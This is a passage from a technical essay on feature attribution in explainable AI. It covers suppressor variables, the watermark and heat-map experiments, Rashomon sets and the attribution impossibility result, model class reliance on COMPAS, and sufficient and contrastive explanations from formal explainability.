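The model f = x₁ − x₂ also depends on x₂. For the input (−0.5, −1.5), the output is 1. If we replace x₂ with its average value of 0, the output becomes −0.5 and the predicted label changes. This happens for about 16% of inputs, exactly those we would misclassify using x₁ alone.

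Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may still need age to judge whether a reading is unusually high, which makes age a suppressor. They suggest that lighting and weather can also be suppressors in photographs.

### The case against citing suppressors

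Haufe and colleagues argue that citing suppressors misleads people. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature significant non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. Many popular methods do not meet this requirement, including gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and many forms of the Shapley value. For the model x₁ − x₂, the gradient is (1, −1), which makes the two features look equally important.

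The argument for judging attributions against the label is based on how people use explanations. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming and colleagues (2022) warn that a doctor checking a model against medical knowledge may wrongly stop trusting a good model after seeing high importance on a variable known to be unrelated to the disease. A scientist may mistake a highlighted gene for a new lead when the model only used it to remove noise. Someone who wants to change an outcome may act on a feature that has no influence on it. All three assume that a highlighted feature is related to the label, which is false for a suppressor.

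Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model uses a suppressor. If something in the world changes n, then x₁ and x₂ change by the same amount, and x₁ − x₂ still equals y. Across the data, the model's output is independent of x₂, so on this view x₂ does not influence the model's predictions, despite its large weight.

### Correct about the data, faithful to the model

The natural reply is that the statistical association property concerns correctness about the data, not faithfulness to the model. An attribution that gives x₂ zero importance correctly reflects that x₂ alone carries no information about the label, but it would be wrong to conclude that changing x₂ would leave the output unchanged. The argument about changing n does not alter this, because changing n changes two of the model's inputs together. The model can be insensitive to that joint change and still be sensitive to each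 input separately.

There are really three questions here, and each of the examples so far has a different set of answers.

| Feature | Is it associated with the label? | Is it associated with the model's output? | Does changing it alone change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tag on horse pictures | yes | yes | yes |
| Fever, for the model that looks only for a rash | yes | no | no |
| Suppressor x₂ | no | no | yes |

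Haufe and colleagues do not dispute that methods can be faithful in the sense of showing what the function depends on, but they say this is not enough for the purposes people have in mind. That seems right for a scientist studying a disease but is less convincing for someone auditing a model. Haufe and colleagues point out that high importance on a protected attribute such as race may mean only that the model removes race-related variance from other features. A rejected applicant may still have a complaint if changing only the recorded race would have changed the decision.

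The statistical association property also forbids too much if we apply it to each feature separately. In correlated XOR, every feature is independent of the label by itself, so the property would forbid citing even X₁, which is indispensable. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough and define suppressors causally instead. A suppressor is a feature connected to the label by a path that contains a collider, which is a variable that two others influence. In the example with noise, both y and n influence x₁, so x₁ is the collider and x₂ is the suppressor.

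This definition depends on knowledge that neither the data nor the model contains. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin tosses and the label is Y = X₁ XOR X₂. We get the same distribution if Y and X₂ are instead the independent fair tosses and X₁ = Y XOR X₂. X₂ is a cause of the label in the first case and a suppressor in the second. Training on either dataset could produce the same network, so no method that uses only the network and its data can distinguish the two cases.

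As a reasonable compromise, *XAI-TRIS* (2024) suggests that methods should either highlight only the truly important features or tell the user whether a highlighted feature is a suppressor. In the age example, an explanation could say that the model depends on age and that age only corrects the blood pressure reading. We can check the dependence on age by querying the model, but checking age's role also requires medical knowledge.

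### Do attributions follow what the network has learned?

Suppressors are a problem even for methods that report a model's dependence correctly. Recent experiments suggest that popular heat maps may not do that either. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heat maps reveal that a network has learned to rely on a watermark. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data:

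- in the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats;
- in the balanced version, it appeared on half of each;
- in the plain version, it never appeared.

They trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on each of the three versions and tested every network on all three. The table gives the percentage chance that a network correctly ranks a random pair of pictures, one from each class.

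| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | Plain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Plain | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded data had learned to use the watermark, since they did much worse when it no longer indicated a dog. Heat maps that reflected this would have given the watermark far more importance for these networks than for the ones trained on balanced data. Clark and colleagues compared five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. With every method, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, whichever data the network was trained on. The watermark's presence explained 45%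 to 67% of the variation in importance, while the type of training data explained only 2% to 3%.

Clark and colleagues conclude that importance is driven mainly by features of the picture that stand out, such as bright areas and sharp edges. A simple edge detector gave similar results. They also reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks performed about as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present, instead of more.

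A second study used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and changed the lightness of whole images. When lightness stopped indicating the class, the scores of networks that had learned to rely on it fell from 96.8 to 64.3 on the same measure. Yet four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of how the network had been trained.

These results show that the maps are a poor guide to whether a feature was informative in training, but they do not by themselves show that the maps are unfaithful. A network that never saw a watermark in training can still react to one. When watermarks appeared, the networks trained on plain pictures fell from 89.8 to 87.1 on the balanced test, so maps that mark the watermark as important may be accurate for those networks.

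The comparison between confounded and balanced training is harder to dismiss. The confounded networks lost 7.3 points when moved from the plain test to the balanced test, and the balanced networks lost only about 0.6, although the two groups' maps were nearly the same. The balanced networks may use the watermarked pixels to cancel the watermark, just as x₁ − x₂ cancels noise, in which case high scores on those pixels would be faithful. Even then, a user looking for a shortcut could not tell from the maps whether the network exploits the watermark or removes it.

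### Removing suppressors from explanations

Researchers have tried several ways to stop attributions from highlighting suppressors, and the methods differ in what they end up explaining. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, start from an older idea for linear models. Instead of reading a feature's weight as its importance, one measures how the feature varies together with the model's output across the data. For the model f = x₁ − x₂, which always equals y, this gives

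Cov(x₁, f) = Cov(y + n, y) = 1,

Cov(x₂, f) = Cov(n, y) = 0.

The weights (1, −1) become the scores (1, 0), so the suppressor gets a score of zero. PatternLocal does the same for non-linear models. It fits a linear surrogate near the input, as LIME does, then measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output among nearby data points.

In one example, the data contain two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. A perfect classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). If s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 0.5, the input is (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) and the gradient of that product is (2, 1, −1). The gradient gives the suppressor x₃ as much weight, in magnitude, as x₂. PatternLocal's scores are proportional to (2, 1, 0).

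This calculation assumes that the features vary together near the input in the same way as in the whole data set, which is reasonable if the neighbourhood is wide. In a very narrow round neighbourhood, the features become almost uncorrelated, and the scores approach the gradient again. So whether PatternLocal removes a suppressor depends on the size of the neighbourhood.

Gjølbye and colleagues use the surrogate's output rather than the true label because using the label "would explain the task, not the model". PatternLocal therefore describes the model, but it measures which features vary with the output rather than which ones the output depends on. As a result, it can give credit to features the model ignores. Suppose a linear model computes f = x₁ and ignores x₃, which is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Covariance with the output gives both features the same score, although changing x₃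 has no effect on the output.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on the XAI-TRIS benchmark, in which networks classify images of block shapes on noisy backgrounds. PatternLocal generally did better than the other methods on the non-linear tasks, except on one with shapes in random positions on a smooth, correlated background, where simple edge detectors did as well or better.

On brain scans with artificial lesions, PatternLocal's average error was 0.166, compared with 0.171 for LIME and 0.101 for Integrated Gradients. The error measures how far the importance in a map would have to move to match the lesions. PatternLocal did best only when the researchers counted just the patches with very high importance. Both benchmarks test whether a map explains the label, because they treat the pixels that determine the label as the correct answer. The researchers also tuned the methods' settings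 against such answers. If a network uses background pixels to remove noise, a map that correctly highlights them scores worse.

Another approach is to whiten the data before training, so that the features are no longer correlated. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) applied five whitening transformations to XAI-TRIS images, trained new models on the transformed images and tested 16 attribution methods. On average, three of the transformations brought explanation performance almost to the level reached on uncorrelated backgrounds, though the improvement varied between methods and models.

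In a theoretical analysis of a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor, only partial regression gave the suppressor a weight of zero, and it was among the least effective techniques on the images. Partial regression predicts each feature from the others and replaces it with what remains after subtracting the prediction. In the example with noise, the best prediction of x₁ from x₂ is x₂ itself, so the new first feature is x₁ − x₂. The new model can ignore its second feature because the transformation has already subtracted x₂, but the output still depends on the original x₂. Whitening also requires a new model, so we can't use it to find out what an existing network relies on.

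Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley goes further and uses knowledge of causes. In their example, a patient has a blood glucose test after ignoring the doctor's request not to eat breakfast. The glucose level is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. About 15% of patients have diabetes. If G is 130 and the patient ate 20 grams of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is about 99%. If the patient ate 100 grams, it is below 0.1%, because breakfast accounts for the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, which a reader could mistake for evidence that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

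The new method measures how much we would learn about the label from a feature if someone had set the other features from outside instead of observing them. If we fixed the glucose level artificially, it would no longer reflect breakfast or diabetes, so we would learn nothing about the disease from knowing about breakfast. Breakfast (C) therefore gets a score of zero. Information about breakfast still matters, but it counts towards the score for glucose.

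Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each and examined how one feature's importance changed when they accounted for another. When the other feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's importance a lot, while setting its value from outside left that importance the same. On real measurements of eight proteins, ordinary Shapley values gave one protein, PKC, a mixed or even negative relevance, while cc-Shapley preserved the slightly positive relevance PKC had by itself.

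The method needs a causal graph, which usually requires expert knowledge, and it does not apply directly to images, where a pixel has no fixed meaning. It also explains the label rather than a trained network. Suppose a doctor asks why a model gave a very low risk to a patient with a glucose level of 130. The correct answer is that the patient had eaten a large breakfast. A score of zero for breakfast would be correct for the disease but would hide why the model predicted a low risk.

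### Which output to explain

If we explain the model rather than the label, we still have to choose which of the model's outputs to explain. A classifier usually computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. We can explain the chosen class's logit, its probability, or the difference between its logit and another class's. These choices can lead to different explanations of the same decision.

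Suppose a classifier has three features, each 0 or 1, and computes the logits

dog = 2·fur + snout,

cat = 2·fur − snout,

car = 4·wheels.

The picture shows an animal with fur, a long snout and no wheels. The logits are 3 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for car, which gives dog a probability of 0.84. The table shows how far each output falls when we switch one feature to its other value.

| Change | Fall in the dog logit | Fall in the dog probability | Fall in dog minus cat |
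|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the fur | 2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Remove the snout | 1 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Add wheels | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |

The most important feature depends on which output is being explained. Fur matters most to the dog logit, the absence of wheels matters most to the probability, and only the snout matters to the choice of dog over cat. All three explanations are faithful to their outputs, but only the last one answers the question "Why a dog and not a cat?"

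A further problem with logits is that the conversion to probabilities depends only on the differences between them, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the prediction. If brightness raised all three logits equally, an explanation of the dog logit would have to cite brightness, even though it affected neither the probabilities nor the decision. Explaining a probability has a different problem, because when the probability is close to 1, even a feature with a large effect on the logits may barely change it. The difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the odds when there are only two classes, avoids both problems in that case, but with more classes one has to decide which alternative to compare with.

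For a language model, we also have to choose whether to explain the whole response or a single token, which is a word or part of one. In Nguyen's translation of "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", explaining only the last word means holding "Le chien est" fixed. The English word "black" should then matter a great deal, but "dog" may matter very little, because "chien" already provides the noun that the adjective has to agree with.

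If we explain the whole translation, the score is the probability of the entire French sentence. Its logarithm is a sum over the tokens:

log p(response | prompt) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens).

Removing "dog" from the prompt now makes "chien" much less likely, so the explanation should cite "dog" as well as "black". The earlier French words can no longer receive credit because they are part of the output.

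## When the data do not settle which function was learned

John and colleagues could classify the features in correlated XOR because they had specified the label for every input that can occur. A network trained on those labels also computes outputs for inputs that never occur, for which no correct label was specified. So even if we decide to explain the network and not the label, the training data may not determine which function we are explaining.

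### Sixteen million functions for eight rows

In correlated XOR, only eight of the 32 possible inputs occur, since X₄ is always the opposite of X₂ and X₅ the opposite of X₃. A function that fits the table perfectly has to give the right label for those eight inputs. For each of the other 24 it can output either 0 or 1, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 such functions. Suppose two trained networks compute two of them:

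A = X₁ XOR X₂,

B = NOT (X₁ XOR X₄).

A and B are both right on every row, and more data from the same source would not distinguish them. They disagree only on the 16 inputs where X₂ equals X₄. For the input (1,0,0,0,1), A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

The table below scores each feature by how much the output changes when we change that feature alone. The scores are the same for every input.

| Feature | Score in A | Score in B |
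|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1 | 0 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0 |
| X₄ | 0 | 1 |
| X₅ | 0 | 0 |

Each list is faithful to its own network, but neither alone describes the concept. A reader with only the first list would conclude that X₄ is useless for predicting the label, and a reader with only the second would conclude the same about X₂.

A perfectly accurate network can even depend on features that are irrelevant to the label. Consider

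C = (X₁ XOR X₂) XOR NOT (X₃ XOR X₅).

In every row of the table, X₃ and X₅ differ, so the last part is 0 and the output is correct. But changing X₃ alone always changes the output. X₁ is the only input that affects the output of all 16,777,216 functions, because the table contains pairs of rows that differ only in X₁ and have different labels.

Each of these networks still has a definite attribution, because we can query it on inputs outside the table, but another network trained on the same data may have a different one.

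### How training selects one function

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data from the same source. Ordinary training and testing compare models only by that performance, so which model training produces depends on incidental choices, such as the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting weights and other random steps in training.

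Underspecified training differs from training on data that the wrong function fits best. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the picture doesn't show, so the most accurate model on such data has to use the ink, and retraining would reproduce the fault. When training is underspecified, an equally accurate model without the fault exists, and retraining may or may not find it.

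D'Amour and colleagues tested deep learning systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In all four areas, models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed did equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a specific behaviour. Networks A and B are a simplified example of this.

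Statisticians call the set of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as

R(ε) = { f in F : expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of f_ref + ε }.

Here F is the class of models considered, f_ref is a reference model that performs well, and ε is the extra loss we tolerate. The size of the Rashomon set depends heavily on F. In correlated XOR with no errors tolerated, the set has 16,777,216 members if F contains all Boolean functions, but only two, A and B, if F is limited to functions of two features.

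### No single ranking fits them all

We might hope to find one ranking of the features that is right for every good model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this is impossible when good models disagree about the order. They consider three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in that model.
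- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if, for every pair of features, it puts one above the other.

Their premise, which they call the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group there is one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take two features j and k from the same group. By the premise, there is a model f in which j is more important and a model f′ in which k is.
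2. Suppose that a ranking has all three properties. Since it is complete, it puts one of the two features above the other. Say it puts j above k.
3. Since it is stable, it also puts j above k for f′.
4. But k is more important in f′, so a faithful ranking would have to put k above j. No ranking can do both. If the ranking had put k above j in step 2, the same contradiction would arise with f.

For example, no complete ranking is right about both network A and network B. Putting X₂ above X₄ is wrong about B, putting X₄ above X₂ is wrong about A, and leaving them tied makes the ranking incomplete.

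The proof is simply that one fixed order can't match two opposite orders. It doesn't use correlation, and its premise doesn't require f and f′ to be accurate. We can add that requirement without changing the proof, and in practice we should, because disagreement with an inaccurate model is not interesting. This result differs from the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which does not concern retraining.

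The paper is a recent preprint. Caraker and colleagues wrote its proof in the language Lean and used a program to check every logical step. They had AI assistance for much of the wider formalisation. The check shows that the conclusion follows from the premise, but not that the premise is true of any particular set of networks.

### When good models disagree about the order

The best argument for the premise uses symmetry. Suppose that swapping columns j and k of the data leaves the joint distribution of features and label unchanged, and that swapping those two inputs in any model in the class gives a model that is also in the class. Then any model that relies more on j has a mirror image that relies more on k and is equally accurate. The premise therefore holds unless every good model treats the two features exactly alike. If we recode X₄ as its opposite, so that it becomes a copy of X₂,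 A and B are mirror images in this sense.

Caraker and colleagues go further and argue that standard training will produce both orders whenever two features are correlated. That seems too strong. Their argument requires both orders to be equally likely, which follows from symmetry but not from correlation alone. Their own results on 32,581 loans include a counterexample. The borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order remained stable under retraining because age contributed about three times as much. The order of two features becomes unreliable only if they are similarly important as well as correlated.

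It is unclear how similar the effects of two correlated features must be for the features' order to reverse. Caraker and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on two features with a correlation of 0.9. When the features had equal effects, their order reversed about half the time, the maximum possible. When the effects were 1.1 and 0.9, the preprint reports a reversal rate of 48% in one table and 0% in another, for what appears to be the same setting.

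There is better evidence that real networks disagree. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on a standard breast cancer data set with 30 measurements per patient, and ranked the measurements by approximate Shapley values. Of the 435 pairs of measurements, 380 changed order more than 10% of the time. Two closely related measurements of tumour cells, worst perimeter and worst area, changed order 40% of the time.

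The approximation is random, so the researchers also explained a single network 20 times. Only 47 pairs changed order more than 10% of the time, and perimeter and area never did. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences between the networks. But random seeds may not account for all of it, since the runs in the main experiments also used different splits of the data. For gradient-boosted trees, another type of model, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 when every run used the same split.

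### One model, an average or a partial order

Since a ranking can't have all three properties, we have to give one up. If the question is why a particular deployed network made its decisions, stability is the natural one to drop. An explanation of A should cite X₂ and not X₄, even though the reverse might be true of a retrained network. The explanation should name the version of the network it describes, and readers should not treat it as a finding about the disease or the borrowers.

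To find out what networks trained this way generally rely on, we can average the scores over many of them. For A and B, the averages are 1 for X₁, 0.5 each for X₂ and X₄, and 0 for the other two features. These averages are faithful to neither network, because neither depends on both X₂ and X₄. They would be faithful to a system that averaged the two networks' outputs, since changing X₂ alone would change its output by 0.5. But DASH, the method Caraker and colleagues propose, averages only the explanations and leaves the deployed model unchanged.

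Averages over a finite number of models rarely tie exactly, and settling a close pair can take many models. Let Δ be the difference between two features' average importances and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. To have at most a 5% chance of getting the order wrong, we need about

M = 2.71 σ² / Δ²

models. For worst perimeter and worst area in boosted trees, Δ/σ was about 0.15, which gives M ≈ 120. Caraker and colleagues report that the order still changed 29.8% of the time with ensembles of 25 models and never with 50. But they had trained only 50 models, so the zero probably means only that there was a single possible ensemble of that size.

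A more cautious option is to keep only the comparisons on which all the good models agree. Caraker and colleagues credit Laberge and colleagues (2023) with observing that rankings across a Rashomon set are inherently partial. For A and B, we could say that X₁ matters at least as much as every other feature and leave the order of X₂ and X₄ open. This is true of both networks, but it leaves out that each network ignores either X₂ or X₄ completely.

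### Ranges that recover strong relevance

We can keep more information by reporting the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in any good model. For correlated XOR, we can measure importance by replacing one feature's value in each row with its value from a randomly chosen row, then measuring how often the model is wrong. We repeat this for each feature.

| Feature | Error after scrambling, all functions that fit | Error after scrambling, functions of two features that fit |
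|---|---|---|
| X₁ | always 50% | always 50% |
| X₂ and X₄ | 0% to 50% | 0% to 50% |
| X₃ and X₅ | 0% to 50% | always 0% |

Scrambling X₁ changes its value half the time, and each change turns the input into another row of the table with the opposite label. Every function that fits the table therefore gets the original label wrong half the time. Scrambling X₂ has the same effect on A but no effect on B.

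Only X₁ has a lower bound above zero, and it is also the only strongly relevant feature. In a broad enough class of models, a lower bound above zero means that the feature is strongly relevant, because otherwise the class would include an equally good model that ignores the feature, and the lower bound would be zero.

Upper bounds are less informative. In the class of all functions, they don't distinguish the weakly relevant X₂ from the irrelevant X₃, because of functions like C. The difference appears only when we restrict the class to simpler functions.

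Pfannschmidt, Göpfert and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to linear models in *FRI*. For classification, they first train a linear classifier and record its training error and the sum of its weights' absolute values. They then consider all linear classifiers for which neither value is higher, apart from a small numerical allowance on the weight sum, and find the smallest and largest weight each feature can have.

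Suppose, for example, that we predict the outcome x₁ + x₃ with a linear model, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and x₄ is unrelated noise. A model without error needs weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1, w₃ = 1 and w₄ = 0, and the smallest possible total size is 2. With the total limited to 2, the ranges are:

| Feature | Smallest weight | Largest weight | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | strongly relevant |
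| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 | weakly relevant |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | irrelevant |

Without the limit, w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −4 would fit equally well, and the upper bounds for x₁ and x₂ would be infinite.

With real data, even a useless feature can receive some weight because the good models are allowed some error, so its upper bound is above zero. Pfannschmidt and colleagues therefore create useless features by shuffling the values of existing ones, and work out the range of upper bounds that these shuffled features typically get. They class a real feature as irrelevant if its upper bound falls within that range.

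Strong relevance in this sense also depends on the class of models. Suppose the outcome equals the input x, and the table also contains x³. Then x is not strongly relevant by John and colleagues' definition, because x³ determines x. But no linear model can recover x exactly from x³, so every error-free linear model must give x a positive weight.

### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues define ranges for more general models. They measure a model's reliance on a feature, or a group of features, as the ratio

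expected loss after scrambling / expected loss before scrambling.

A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest ratio in the Rashomon set. (The ratio is undefined for a model that makes no errors, which is why the table for correlated XOR gives error rates.)

They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its formula is secret, so they trained models to predict its violence risk score for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They used a flexible class of models based on similarity between defendants, and accepted those whose loss was at most about 10% above that of a good reference model.

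| Scrambled features | Reliance of the reference model | Range over good models |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

At least one good model hardly relies on race and sex, but scrambling them raises the loss of other good models by up to 56%. The lower bound for the second group is well above 1, so every good model relies on that group, but this doesn't tell us which of its three features is indispensable. Looking only at the reference model would have suggested that race and sex barely matter, and we would have missed how much an equally plausible model could rely on them.

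Applying these ranges to COMPAS itself means assuming that the class contains a good model that relies on each group as much as COMPAS does. Low reliance on recorded race also doesn't rule out indirect reliance, because biased policing can affect a person's number of prior offences.

When features are strongly correlated, the ranges become wide, so Fisher and colleagues also propose a conditional version, which exchanges a feature's values only between cases that agree on all the other features. This avoids combinations that never occur. In correlated XOR, X₄ determines X₂, so X₂ can never change, and both A and B have zero reliance on it. Only X₁ still matters. The conditional version thus recovers strong relevance, but it can no longer distinguish A from B, because they differ only on inputs that never occur. It is therefore more useful for finding what the label requires than for finding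 what a given network uses.

Fisher and colleagues described calculating the exact range of scores across good models as an open problem for neural networks. Researchers can retrain a network many times and report the range they find, but the true range may be wider because training may never reach some of the good models.

### Checking by retraining

To find out whether the problem affects a particular explanation, we can retrain the network on the same data with several new seeds, discard any run that is clearly less accurate, and compare explanations of the same inputs produced by the same method. Explaining one of the networks several times shows how much of the variation comes from the explanation method. If the attributions still differ, each may be faithful to its own network.

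Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and calculating, for each pair of features,

Z = |average difference in importance| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M),

where M is the number of models. If Z is below 1.96, they treat the order as unreliable. In a data set on German borrowers, for example, Z was 0.64 for a borrower's type of job and whether they had a telephone, and the order changed 40% of the time.

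Z concerns the average over M models, so even when it is high, a single network may reverse the average order. By the preprint's approximation, the chance of a reversal is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −Z/√M. With Z = 1.96, that is about 19% for five models and 35% for 25. Someone who plans to explain individual networks should therefore also count how often the order reverses. Five runs are few for this purpose, because if 10% of networks reverse the order, all five runs will show the usual order 59% of the time.

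Retraining shows how much an explanation depends on the particular run. A more direct way to find out which function a given network has learned is to test it on inputs where the candidates disagree, as D'Amour and colleagues do with stress tests. For A and B, one input with X₂ = X₄ is enough. With real data, someone first has to think of the right input, and it may be so unlike the training data that the network's output has little bearing on its behavior in use.

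## Finding the inputs that guarantee or can overturn one decision

A feature can matter to the function a network computes without mattering to the decision we want to explain. The earlier four-feature network computes x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), so x₂ is relevant to the function, but changing x₂ alone at (1,1,1,1) doesn't change the output. To explain the decision at (1,1,1,1), we need a definition of relevance that starts from that input.

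Formal explainability is a field that uses logic and automated proof to explain classifiers. It explains a single decision by looking for features that guarantee the decision or features that could overturn it.

### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Let f be a classifier and v the input to explain. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give exact definitions of both ideas. A set S of features is sufficient if

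f(x) = f(v) for every input x that agrees with v on S.

The set of all features is always sufficient, so the interesting sets are minimal ones, which lose the guarantee if we drop any feature. Another name for a minimal sufficient set is an abductive explanation. A set Y can overturn the decision if

f(x) ≠ f(v) for some input x that agrees with v outside Y.

It is a contrastive set if it can overturn the decision but would no longer do so if we dropped any feature from it.

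At (1,1,1,1), the four-feature network has two minimal sufficient sets, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Holding x₁ and x₂ at 1 keeps the output at 1 whatever the other features are, but holding only one of them does not. The minimal contrastive sets are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. The set {x₂, x₃} is minimal even though it is larger than {x₁}, because changing only x₂ or only x₃ would not overturn the decision.

Each of these lists determines the other, because a set is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive set. Suppose S is sufficient but shares no feature with some contrastive set Y. Then we could overturn the decision by changing only features in Y while every feature in S kept its value, so S would not be sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some input agrees with v on S but gets a different output. The features on which that input differs from v can overturn the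 decision, so they include a contrastive set that shares no feature with S.

The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal sets that share at least one input with every contrastive set. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the contrastive sets are the minimal sets that share at least one input with every minimal sufficient set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces this duality to Reiter's work on diagnosis, and *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves a version for inputs with some values missing.

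The duality also helps us find the sufficient set with the fewest features. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), it is often faster to compute contrastive sets and then find the smallest set that meets them all than to search for this sufficient set directly. Even an incomplete list of contrastive sets helps. If we know only the contrastive set {x₁}, the smallest set that meets it is {x₁}. We check {x₁} and find that it is not sufficient, because setting x₂ and x₃ to 0 changes the output, so {x₂, x₃} is also a contrastive set. Any set that meets both has at least two features, so once we have checked that {x₁, x₂} is sufficient, we know that no smaller set is.

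### Necessary, replaceable and irrelevant features

A feature is necessary for a decision if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. This is true exactly when changing that feature alone can change the decision:

- Suppose changing feature i alone can change the decision. A set without i leaves i free to change, so it cannot be sufficient. Every sufficient set therefore contains i.
- Suppose changing i alone can never change the decision. Then all the other features together are sufficient. We can drop features from this set until it is minimal, and the result is a minimal sufficient set without i, so i is not necessary.

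Blum and Langley call a feature relevant to a function if two inputs that differ only in that feature have different outputs. A feature is necessary for the decision at v if this holds with v as one of the two inputs. A feature is therefore relevant to the whole function exactly when it is necessary for at least one decision.

A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, or equivalently to at least one contrastive set. To prove the first direction, take a minimal sufficient set that contains feature i. If we remove i, the remaining features have nothing in common with some contrastive set. The original sufficient set did share a feature with that contrastive set, so the shared feature must be i. The converse has the same proof with the two kinds of set exchanged.

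| Feature at (1,1,1,1) | Minimal sufficient sets with it | Contrastive sets with it | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} | {x₁} | necessary |
| x₂ | {x₁, x₂} | {x₂, x₃} | relevant but replaceable |
| x₃ | {x₁, x₃} | {x₂, x₃} | relevant but replaceable |
| x₄ | none | none | irrelevant |

A feature can also be irrelevant to a particular decision even if the function uses it. Marques-Silva and Huang give the example of a decision tree that outputs 1 when x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. At (0,0,0,0) the output is 0, and the only minimal sufficient set is {x₂, x₃, x₄}. With those three features at 0, the output is 0 whatever x₁ is, so x₁ is irrelevant to this decision. Its Shapley value is still the largest in magnitude.

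Necessary and replaceable features resemble strongly and weakly relevant ones. A feature is necessary if it is in every minimal sufficient set, just as it is strongly relevant if it is in every Markov boundary. But strong relevance concerns the label on inputs that occur, while necessity concerns the network's output on every possible input. In correlated XOR, where X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, network A computes X₁ XOR X₂. Its only minimal sufficient set at every input is {X₁, X₂}. So X₂ is necessary for all of A's decisions and X₄ is irrelevant to them, although both are weakly relevant to the label.

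The parallel is also imperfect for replaceable features. They always belong to some minimal sufficient set, but a weakly relevant feature may not belong to any Markov boundary. In Blum and Langley's five-example table, x₂ to x₁₀ are weakly relevant but belong to no Markov boundary.

Suppressors can be necessary too. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts a positive label at (−0.5, −1.5), and we can reverse the prediction by changing either feature alone. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₁, x₂}. This is correct but not very informative, because it covers only these two exact values, while any input with x₁ greater than x₂ gets the same label. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that explanations cannot reflect relationships between features if they constrain each feature individually. It proposes fixing neuron activations instead,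 which can express a condition on several features together.

### Accepting a high probability

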